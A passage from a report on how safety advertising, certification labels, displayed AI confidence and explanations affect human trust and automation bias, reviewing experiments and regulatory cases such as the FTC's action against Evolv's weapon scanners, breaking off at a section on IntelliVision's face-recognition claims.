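| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

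After the training, 88 of the 90 participants knew that they had to watch the road the whole time. But before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a crash in all eight dangerous situations the researchers described, though the car probably could not have handled most of them. An advertisement can therefore state the main warning clearly and still leave people with false beliefs about the details.

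Singer and Jenness suggest that a name can influence people who recognise it as misleading. That is possible, but the 42% who recognised "AutonoDrive" as misleading may not be the people it misled.

The driving results are harder to interpret. The system allowed people to take their hands off the wheel, so doing this more often was not misuse in itself. A better test came when the system handed back control without warning near the end of its mapped area. More of the AutonoDrive group took more than five seconds to respond, but the groups did not differ significantly at the four-second limit the researchers had chosen in advance. The researchers also told some slow drivers to take the wheel, which made the comparison less clear. Because the name and the training materials changed together, the experiment can't show how much the name mattered.

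A 2018 study in a German driving simulator, described by Singer and Jenness, provides stronger evidence of harm. Körber, Baseler and Bengler gave people introductory material that either promoted or lowered trust in the same automated car. Those who read the trust-promoting version spent more time looking away from the road and were less likely to step in when the car's performance became doubtful. When the car handed back control in a dangerous situation, they reacted more slowly and were more likely to crash.

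Vaguer praise seems to raise trust less. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge three scenarios involving cars. The choice of word made no significant difference to their judgements, but people who read about "trustworthy" AI thought it would be easier to use and saw it as more benevolent. This increase in trust was unwarranted, because a car's software has no goodwill towards its passengers.

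### Certification labels

A certification label indicates that someone has checked an AI system, but often not how well the system works. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) tested a real one, the "Digital Trust Label", on 302 Swiss adults. Participants read about a high-stakes AI system, such as medical diagnosis, and a low-stakes one, such as music recommendation. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated both again as if each had earned it.

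Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes systems and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. People also became more willing to use them. The label covers security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, so people who worried about their data had a good reason to trust the systems more. But its reliability criteria are about things like keeping the service running, and it gives no accuracy figure. In separate interviews, some people warned that such a label could lead to "blind trust". One wanted to know whether a system had been right 99% of the time or only 80%.

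The size of the effect is uncertain because everyone rated the same systems twice, with the label introduced in between, and may have guessed what the researchers expected. The foundation behind the label paid a small part of the study's costs but had no role in the research. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports three further studies in which a simple label increased trust and people's intention to use AI.

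*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals raised trust in an AI system only among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted seals showing that the system had been formally verified, but understood these least.

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues tested that kind of seal. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to let an adviser invest any part of it. One group had an AI adviser with no seal. A second group's AI had a certificate from TÜV, a testing organisation that Germans know for its car inspections. A third group was told that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the AI would work correctly, including by respecting their investment preferences. The rest had a human adviser.

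A proof of this kind is much stronger evidence than an ordinary test because it covers every input that customers might enter, while testers can try only some of them. It could show, for instance, that the AI never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious customer, but not that the portfolios it does recommend will make money.

| | No seal | Certified | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
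| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| How well people felt they understood the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |

The differences in trust and investment were not statistically significant. The median investment was €65,000 for the proven adviser and €50,000 for the other two, but this difference was also not significant in a test suited to such uneven data. People who trusted their adviser more invested more, so the amount invested was a reasonable measure of reliance, even though the money was imaginary.

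Chance is unlikely to explain why Scharowski and colleagues found an effect and Tausch and colleagues did not. In the Swiss study, the label raised trust in high-stakes systems by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. In the German study, the certificate probably raised trust by no more than about 0.13 of a standard deviation, if at all.

A simple explanation for the difference between the two studies' results is that Tausch and colleagues told people what each seal left out. Next to the certificate, participants read that it did not ensure that the adviser "functions correctly". If this explanation is right, a company that states a certificate's limits may get little extra trust from it, which gives the company a reason not to state them. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a "trust tipping point" theory, in which labels work best on systems that people already find moderately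 trustworthy. That theory doesn't explain the difference, because people in both studies started near the middle of the scale.

A lack of effect on trust can mean that trust is poorly calibrated. The proof was real evidence about one part of the adviser's behaviour, so it should have led people to rely on that part more. They felt they understood the adviser better, but they didn't trust it more.

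These experiments also can't show whether labels help people choose the better product, which is their main intended benefit, because every version of the product is equally reliable. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) used a simulated market of good and bad AI systems and found that even partial disclosure of quality could improve people's decisions.

A label may also help people use an imperfect product. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of an academic study, describes an experiment in which 644 people used AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people with a certified system trusted it more than those with an uncertified one (3.53 compared with 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. When the system was unreliable, certification also made people more likely to correct their own mistakes after good advice. This improved their judgement only if certification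 did not also make them accept more wrong advice.

### Confidence and explanations

An AI product can also signal its reliability by saying how sure it is of each answer. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested such statements on 184 people using 20 logic puzzles in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026). Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's answer with a statement of high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on half the puzzles, so they could measure reliance by recording when people changed their answers.

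On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence was well calibrated, meaning high when it was right and low when it was wrong. On seven it was miscalibrated, meaning low when it was right and high when it was wrong, and on the other five it was medium. People's accuracy improved by 20 percentage points on the well-calibrated puzzles but by only about two on the miscalibrated ones.

False confidence made people more likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Among people who started with the right answer, the odds of switching were 0.14 when the AI gave wrong advice with low confidence and 0.46 when it did so with high confidence. Odds of 1 would mean that switching and keeping the right answer were equally common, so most people kept their answer in both cases.

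Too little confidence from the AI also did harm. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI offered the right one, they usually kept their mistake if the AI sounded unsure. A similar measure, which compared keeping the mistake with correcting it, was 5.96 when the AI sounded unsure and 0.53 when it sounded sure.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the AI's confidence was miscalibrated. But participants may instead have followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice, which would have worked well on the calibrated puzzles and badly on the others. Wrong advice was miscalibrated exactly when it was highly confident, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The puzzles also differed between conditions and came in a fixed order, which may account for part of the 18-point gap.

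After each puzzle, participants rated the AI's usefulness from 1 to 4. Confident advice scored 2.48 on average and hesitant advice 1.87, a gap of 0.61. The gap between calibrated and miscalibrated advice was only 0.12. A company designing for these ratings would raise them about five times as much by making the AI sound confident as by making its confidence accurate.

Displayed confidence can still be among the most useful information a product provides. Fregosi and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores helped people identify when following the AI was risky. They also cite Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), who found that overstating an AI's confidence can sometimes make people more accurate, because people often misread probabilities. Overstatement helps when people would otherwise ignore good advice, but it becomes more dangerous if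 the AI gets worse and its displayed confidence stays high.

Explanations can have a similar effect. Suppose a text detector flags an essay as machine-written and highlights three stiff phrases. The teacher agrees that the phrases are stiff and becomes more confident that the detector is right. But honest students write stiff phrases too, so the highlighting may look just as convincing when the detector is wrong.

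Researchers call it the "white-box paradox" when an explanation makes wrong advice look reliable. Fregosi and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Cabitza and colleagues (2023) as evidence of it. They also describe the opposite problem, in which a confusing explanation leads people to reject correct advice. However, they also cite Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations can reduce overreliance.

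Another reason for caution is that many AI explanations come from a second, simpler model that only approximates the one being explained, as Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. These explanations may be clear and persuasive without describing what the original model did. The paper cites Hoffman, who reviewed 34 explanation systems and found that most gave shallow and inadequate explanations. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts check an AI system's predictions against real outcomes.

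### Taking more risks with more protection

Safety features can also change what people do outside the product. Risk compensation, sometimes called the Peltzman effect, is the tendency to take more risks when feeling protected. A driver whose car can brake by itself might follow the car ahead more closely, and a parent who expects an alert might ask their child fewer questions.

This need not make anyone less safe than before. Suppose a feature prevents a share s of accidents, a driver believes it prevents a share b, and accidents rise in proportion to how much risk she takes. If she wants to face the same danger as before, she will take 1/(1 − b) times as much risk. Compared with having no feature, her actual danger is then multiplied by

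(1 − s)/(1 − b).

If she is right about the feature, this equals 1. She is no safer than before, but she has gained some freedom or saved some effort. If the feature prevents 20% of accidents and its advertising convinced her it prevents 50%, the result is 1.6, so she will have 60% more accidents than without it. A driver who didn't change her behavior would have 20% fewer. Most people probably fall between these two drivers, but the formula shows how an exaggerated claim can make a useful feature harmful.

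Driver surveys are consistent with some risk compensation. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes drivers who considered certain activities unsafe with their system off but safe with it on. This belief was most common among Super Cruise users and least common among Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. IIHS thinks marketing probably contributed, since television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song. But the systems also worked differently, and different kinds of people bought them, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the commercials.

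The design of a feature may matter as much as its advertising. Some partial automation systems stay on when the driver steers a little. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners, in which drivers with this kind of system were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in worrying situations. This too is only a correlation, and the drivers were predicting their own behaviour.

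The experiment by Singer and Jenness is better evidence that messages matter, because it randomly assigned people to them. The AutonoDrive group was more willing to eat or use a phone while driving with the system on. Before the drive, they were also more willing to go faster than usual, but on the road the two groups' average speeds did not differ significantly. The study gave them little opportunity to speed, since the system controlled the car for over 90% of the route and the researcher asked anyone who exceeded 70 miles per hour to slow down. The German simulator study is more convincing about behaviour, because people who read the trust-promoting material looked away from the road more.

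With a chatbot, the extra risk may come from what people reveal. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of recent economic experiments, concludes that people may disclose too much data to AI systems, rely too heavily on bad ones, or underuse good ones. A privacy setting might encourage someone to describe a medical problem they would otherwise have kept private. That is good if the setting protects the information, but bad if it only limits who can see the conversation while the company still stores it.

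A company could test whether privacy claims raise trust by giving two random groups the same chatbot, telling only one group about its privacy protections, and comparing how many sensitive details each group shares. For parental alerts, it could tell only some parents that the alerts exist and compare how often the two groups talk to their children about the children's chatbot conversations. If the parents who knew about the alerts did so less often, the company would need to weigh the crises that the alerts caught against those that parents no longer noticed themselves.

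### What the experiments mean for safety advertising

The experiments support a limited criticism of safety advertising, that a message can make people expect more from a product that has not improved and sometimes change what they do. The evidence is strongest for displays of confidence and for names and materials that exaggerate a product's abilities, and mixed for certification labels. None of the experiments followed customers through a real advertising campaign, so they don't measure how much overtrust such campaigns cause in everyday use.

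They also don't show that every message that raises trust does harm. Suppose that a badge makes people follow an extra share x of a product's right advice and an extra share y of its wrong advice. If the product is right a share r of the time, and people go wrong when they reject right advice but find the right answer when they reject wrong advice, their share of correct decisions changes by

rx − (1 − r)y.

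If a badge makes people follow a product's advice 10 percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by six points when the product is right 80% of the time but falls by two points when it is right only 40% of the time. This is the best argument for raising trust in a good product, but it depends on how reliable the product is, which the badge doesn't show.

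It also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. With many safety products, one missed danger can matter more than many correct reassurances, so the product would have to be far more reliable before the badge did any good, as with the bookkeeper's invoices. A message that lowers y by helping people recognise wrong advice can help at any level of reliability, as long as they keep following the correct advice.

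A company can test whether a safety advertisement misleads people before publishing it. It can show the advertisement to one random group and a plain description to another, ask both groups what the product will do in situations where the company already knows the answer, and then have them use it. If the advertisement leads more people to believe, for example, that a car watches for vehicles alongside it when it doesn't, the advertisement is misleading, even if every sentence in it is true.

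## Whether users notice failures and correct their trust

Experiments on automation bias suggest that people often neither notice an automated product's mistakes nor change their behavior because of them. Inflated claims may therefore do lasting harm. To correct their trust, someone who bought a text detector advertised as 98.3% accurate would have to notice its mistakes and start checking its results.

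### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated system didn't flag it, as when a parent dismisses a worry because no alert has come. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students flew simulated flights in which they kept a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them which button to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

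Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave the wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, while students without it overlooked 3% of them. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% on average when it was actually 94%. They still acted on the aid's mistakes, even when instruments they knew to be perfect contradicted it. A customer who learns a product's true error rate may therefore keep relying on it as before.

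The aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others. They got about 11 more right among the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer right among the other 12. On those figures, the aid would have done more harm than good if a mistake on one of the 12 was more than 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the 88. Mistakes about the dangers a safety product misses may easily be that harmful.

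Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said the alert message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

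Skitka offered several explanations, including mental shortcuts, deference to the computer as an authority, and the tendency to make less effort when sharing a job. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, put more weight on attention. People become complacent about automation when they also have tasks to do by hand, and attend to those instead. That is often sensible, but it means they check less often for evidence of the automation's errors. When they notice no errors, checking even less seems justified. Experts become complacent too, and practice alone does not prevent it.

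In Skitka's experiment, though, students with the aid watched the gauges less than the others but did not follow the moving target significantly better. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) also warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about why errors of omission happen. An employer who thinks staff trust a system too much will probably send them on a course, which won't help someone who has too many screens to watch.

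### Professionals given wrong advice

Knowing the subject gives people some protection against AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. Its first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

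| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They could catch a bad suggestion only by reading the image well enough themselves, which probably explains why experience helped. The researchers decided which suggestions would be wrong, so the results don't show how accurate any AI system was. Every radiologist received a suggestion for every image, so the results also don't show how they would have done without suggestions.

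Language models can mislead doctors in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT as well as their usual sources. Half received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six patients.

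About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% for doctors given unaltered advice and 73.3% for doctors given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the gap came entirely from the three patients for whom the advice was flawed, scores on those patients were about 28 points lower.

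Some of this loss may not be automation bias. The doctors given flawed advice also lacked the correct advice that the others had for those three patients, and no group worked without AI for comparison. But they still did worse than the other group, despite their training and their freedom to ignore ChatGPT.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They recorded people's first answers before giving any advice, and the advice was random. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

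In two experiments, people often reversed their answers when a robot disagreed with them, even though it had introduced itself as fallible. In the first, with 135 participants, they reversed 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 participants, they reversed 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41.3%.

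Participants never learned which answers were correct, so they could judge the robot only by how often it disagreed with them, which was half the time. Assuming its errors were unrelated to theirs, a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with people who were right 72% of the time on about a third of the images. But each person judged only 12 images, and in about one session in six, that robot would have disagreed with them at least half the time. So even a participant who counted the disagreements could not have been sure that the robot was useless.

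*Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025), which appears to draw on these experiments, argues that AI systems should gauge people's overtrust and counter it where necessary. The experiments are better evidence that people overtrust than that a system can correct this, because most people followed the robot despite its warning about itself.

### Evidence of weaker automation bias

Some recent results are more reassuring. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target identification task. They answered, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then answer again. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

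Both figures are far below those from the robot experiments. The robot tasks were harder, which may explain much of the difference, since people are harder to mislead when they have good reason to believe their own answers. Holbrook's participants rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, and those who deferred to the robot had been less sure than those who didn't.

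Kahn and colleagues think that military education and familiarity with AI may have made the cadets more discerning, but they say they can't prove it. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The doctors in Pakistan had also trained for this problem, but did worse.

Motivation may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without it tested specialists on tasks like their real work. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were probably in a hurry. The radiologists show that specialists can still make serious errors on familiar work, although no patient depended on their answers either.

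The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A company may therefore weaken users' checking just by making "accept" quicker to click than "edit", even if it claims nothing about reliability.

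### Why rare failures teach slowly

In most of these experiments, the advice was wrong so often that a careful person had several chances to catch it. Good commercial products fail much less often, which makes their reliability harder to learn. If a product fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failure in n uses is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an AI system fails once in every 1,000 uses on average, 61% of users will see no failures in 500 uses. If the seller claimed that it fails only once in 100,000 uses, these users would have no reason to doubt the claim, even though the true failure rate is 100 times higher.

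A clean record can only rule out high failure rates. To find the highest rate that still fits the record, with 95% confidence, we ask what value of p would give a run of n successes only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 500 uses without a failure, a user can be confident only that the product fails less than about once in 167 uses. This also assumes that the product hasn't changed and that the user keeps giving it the same kind of task.

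The calculations so far apply only if users notice every failure. If they notice only a share d of failures, the chance of a clean record becomes (1 − dp)ⁿ and the bound becomes 3/(dn). Suppose users notice one failure in ten and the true failure rate is one in 1,000. After 500 uses, about 95% of them will have noticed no failures, and their clean record rules out only failure rates above 6%. If users never notice failures, they can't learn anything about the failure rate from a clean record of any length.

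Users of many safety products rarely find out about the failures that matter most. School guards soon notice a scanner's false alarms, but a student who gets a knife past it has good reason to keep quiet. The guards could work for years without learning whether the scanner catches 95% of weapons or 50%.

Making a product more reliable can make its users less likely to catch the errors that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The improved product may still be safer overall, as the aid was in Skitka's experiment.

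### Three good weeks with a cat-feeding robot

In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) simulated this process over time. They asked 110 people, mostly students, to imagine a 28-day holiday during which a robot fed their cat. Each day, participants chose between a safari and a dull car trip to check on the feeding. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed three days in a row.

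| | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Each cat could survive two and a half days without food, so a check every other day would have saved it. People checked nearly that often in the first week but less often by the third, and 58% of the cats died.

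Participants saw whether the robot had fed the cat only on the days they checked, about eight times in the first three weeks. Eight successes rule out only daily failure rates above about 31%. Participants' trust rose as if they had much stronger evidence, perhaps because they counted every pleasant safari day as a success.

Ullrich and colleagues also varied what people saw beforehand, which makes the study a small test of marketing. Some watched a video of the robot preparing food properly and others watched it fail. Before the holiday, average trust was 6.5 in the first group and 3.5 in the second. After a week, it was 7.6 and 6.8. Good and bad customer reviews had a smaller initial effect, which faded by the end of the first week. Neither the video nor the reviews significantly changed how often people checked or how many cats died.

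This partly supports the idea that experience corrects the effects of marketing, because a three-point gap in trust shrank to less than one point within a week. But it shrank mainly because people who had seen the robot fail came to trust it almost as much as the others did. The failure had been a fair warning, and a few days of good performance removed most of its effect.

The reviews mattered again after the robot failed, when trust fell to 2.98 among people who had read good reviews and to 3.87 among those who had read bad ones. This fits the older finding that people who expect automation to be perfect may reject it when it isn't. But the cat was imaginary, and people might check on a real one more often.

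### When people turn against a system

The sharp drop in the fourth week shows that people can also react strongly to failure. In the experiments on algorithm aversion, many people abandoned a good forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes. Trusting a system too little can be as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

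These findings fit with automation bias better than they first appear to. If failures happen with probability p and the user notices a share d of them, the average wait for a noticed failure is

1/(dp) uses.

In the forecasting studies, people saw the true result next to each forecast, and the forecasts were often some way off, so the wait to notice a failure was very short. In the robot experiments, nobody saw the correct answers, so the wait never ended. Most commercial products are in between, and d tends to fall as people trust a product more and check it less.

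The bookkeeper's invoice reader was advertised as 99.9% reliable but is only 98% reliable. Suppose that once she stops checking, she notices only one wrong payment in five. She will then process 250 invoices on average before she notices one. Not checking costs her an extra $15 per invoice on average, so by then she can expect to have lost $3,750. Experience may still correct her trust, but only after the inflated claim has done much of its damage. A parent who relies on self-harm alerts may discover a missed alert only when the child is in hospital.

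People who notice an AI tool's errors don't always reject it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with errors in one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success.

Their average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, a chance to use it would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Its value fell by 20 cents from the best version to the worst, but bids fell by only six. People bid too little for the best version and nearly the right amount for the worst, which is the poor resolution that Lee and See describe. Some people may have bid low because they doubted their own ability to write the prompts, which also affected success.

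Anthis and colleagues expected people to react more strongly to errors on easy diagrams, because a tool that fails at easy tasks seems unpredictable. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants saw every error and a summary of the results but still adjusted only partly.

Danger can make people follow a system they have just seen fail. Ullrich and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette and others in which people watched a guide robot succeed or fail, then had to leave a building filling with smoke. They followed the robot even if it had failed, and even when they noticed it going the wrong way. In earlier tests in a virtual building, where nobody was at risk, people had not followed a faulty robot. People in an emergency may have no better plan, or be glad to hand over the responsibility.

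People are most likely to stop using a system when its error is obvious and they can easily do the job another way. They are most likely to keep relying on it when its errors are silent or rare, when checking takes effort, or when they doubt their own judgement. Safety products often meet several of the conditions for continued reliance, because people buy them to detect things they can't easily detect themselves.

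Whether a customer should drop a product after one failure depends partly on when it happens. The chance of a failure in the first ten uses is about 1% if the product is 99.9% reliable and about 40% if it is 95% reliable. An early failure is therefore strong evidence against a claim of 99.9% reliability, and a customer who starts checking everything is reacting sensibly. After 1,000 clean uses, a single failure is roughly what one would expect at 99.9% reliability, and a customer who gives up is probably overreacting.

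### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

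Article 14 does not yet apply. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to delay it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. General chatbots usually fall outside the high-risk category, so the article will do little for a parent who relies on a chatbot's alerts.

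Awareness alone is also a weak safeguard, since Skitka's students, Holbrook's participants and the doctors in Pakistan all had reason to know the advice might be wrong. The duty to let people detect malfunctions could achieve more, because people can't correct for failures they don't see. A hospital buying a diagnostic system could ask its maker how and how soon staff would find out that a result was wrong.

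## Products whose safety claims went beyond the tests

People who can't see a product's failures have to rely on the seller's claims. In the six cases below, someone outside the company compared those claims with the evidence. Only the case against Tesla ended in a ruling that the claims were misleading. Evolv, IntelliVision, Workado and Pieces settled with government agencies, so the allegations against them remain unproven. The evidence about legal research tools comes from academic researchers.

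### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells Express, a scanner that people walk through at the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of the objects they carry. Evolv told shareholders in a proxy statement that its products "reliably detect guns, improvised explosives, and large knives while ignoring harmless items", according to an investors' complaint published by the law firm Bernstein Liebhard (2024). Evolv also said they screened people up to ten times faster than the alternatives, at up to 70% lower cost. In November 2024, the FTC took action against Evolv, alleging that it had advertised Express as able to detect all weapons. By then the scanners were in more than 800 schools.

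In 2021, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, based at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's Express scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Evolv released a 25-page report in which the scanner performed fairly well. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes a 52-page version that became public only because someone mistakenly released it to IPVM, a technology firm that had filed a records request. In that version, Express caught most guns but missed two very small handguns on two attempts, and it caught only 58% of knives.

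Evolv's marketing called the test "third party validation" by "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC also disputed this. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the agency alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences. If this is true, even a school that asked for an independent test would have received one that Evolv had helped to shape.

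The FTC also alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, a student got a seven-inch knife past a scanner, and someone used it to stab another student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If half of 1,000 students set off the alarm each morning and each search takes 30 seconds, guards spend more than four extra hours a day on searches. Schools had to choose between catching more knives and keeping staffing low, though Evolv had advertised that its scanners did both.

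In 2023 Evolv introduced another setting meant to catch more knives. It told schools that its Express scanner would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that they might need more staff. It also suggested conveyor belts so that students could send harmless items around the scanner, which made Express more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on. In a complaint quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the FTC called the difference between "weapons detection" and metal detection "solely a marketing distinction", because Express detects only metal objects.

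The October 2022 stabbing is the clearest harm in the six cases. NBC Chicago lists later stabbings at schools with Evolv scanners in Columbus and in Buffalo, New York, but the knives may not have come in through the scanners. It's also uncertain whether a metal detector would have stopped the 2022 attack.

Evolv agreed to a settlement in which it "neither admits nor denies" the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) forbids Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results unless it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. Evolv also had to let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but the schools did not get back what they had already paid. Ferguson explained that the Supreme Court has limited this kind of FTC case to forward-looking relief,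 and he thought even the right to cancel was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority.

Schools that had first tried the scanners in a pilot of at least 30 days could not cancel, presumably because they had seen for themselves how well Express worked. But a school learns much more from a pilot about false alarms than about missed weapons. If 1,000 students arrive each day and one in 10,000 carries a weapon, students will bring in about three weapons over 30 school days. If all three are knives and the scanner catches 58% of knives, there is about an 80% chance that it will miss at least one, and the school will probably never find out.

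The FTC prescribed the wording of the letter sent to schools that could cancel. The letter said the agency considered some of Evolv's marketing misleading, but it included no detection or false alarm rate. Schools could learn from it that their trust might be too high, but not how high it should be.

Evolv disputes the allegations. It told NBC Chicago that the FTC had challenged only how it described its products in past marketing, not their "core efficacy", and that it had always encouraged customers to run their own tests. Evolv is partly right about the marketing, because a scanner that misses some knives can still make a school safer. But the FTC did dispute how well Express detected weapons at ordinary settings, which a school needs to know when deciding how many guards to keep at the door.

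Evolv is still growing. Evolv Technologies' *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed in March 2026, reports revenue of $145.9 million in 2025, up 40% in a year, and nearly 250 new customers. The company added 70 more in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). In November 2026, police charged a student at a Texas high school after an Evolv system detected a gun, according to KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026). That detection is a real success, but schools can't learn from a list of detections how many weapons the system missed.

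Evolv also describes its products more carefully now. In the proxy statement, it said that they "reliably detect" weapons, while in the 2026 filing it calls them "designed to help create safer environments". The new wording is easier to defend because it describes an aim, which no test result could contradict. For the same reason, a school learns less from it than it would from an honest detection rate.

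### IntelliVision's claim of zero bias

IntelliVision Technologies sells face-recognition software, mostly for home security systems and smart-home panels. It advertised that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and performed with "zero gender or racial bias". It also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, and said nobody could fool the system with a photo or video.

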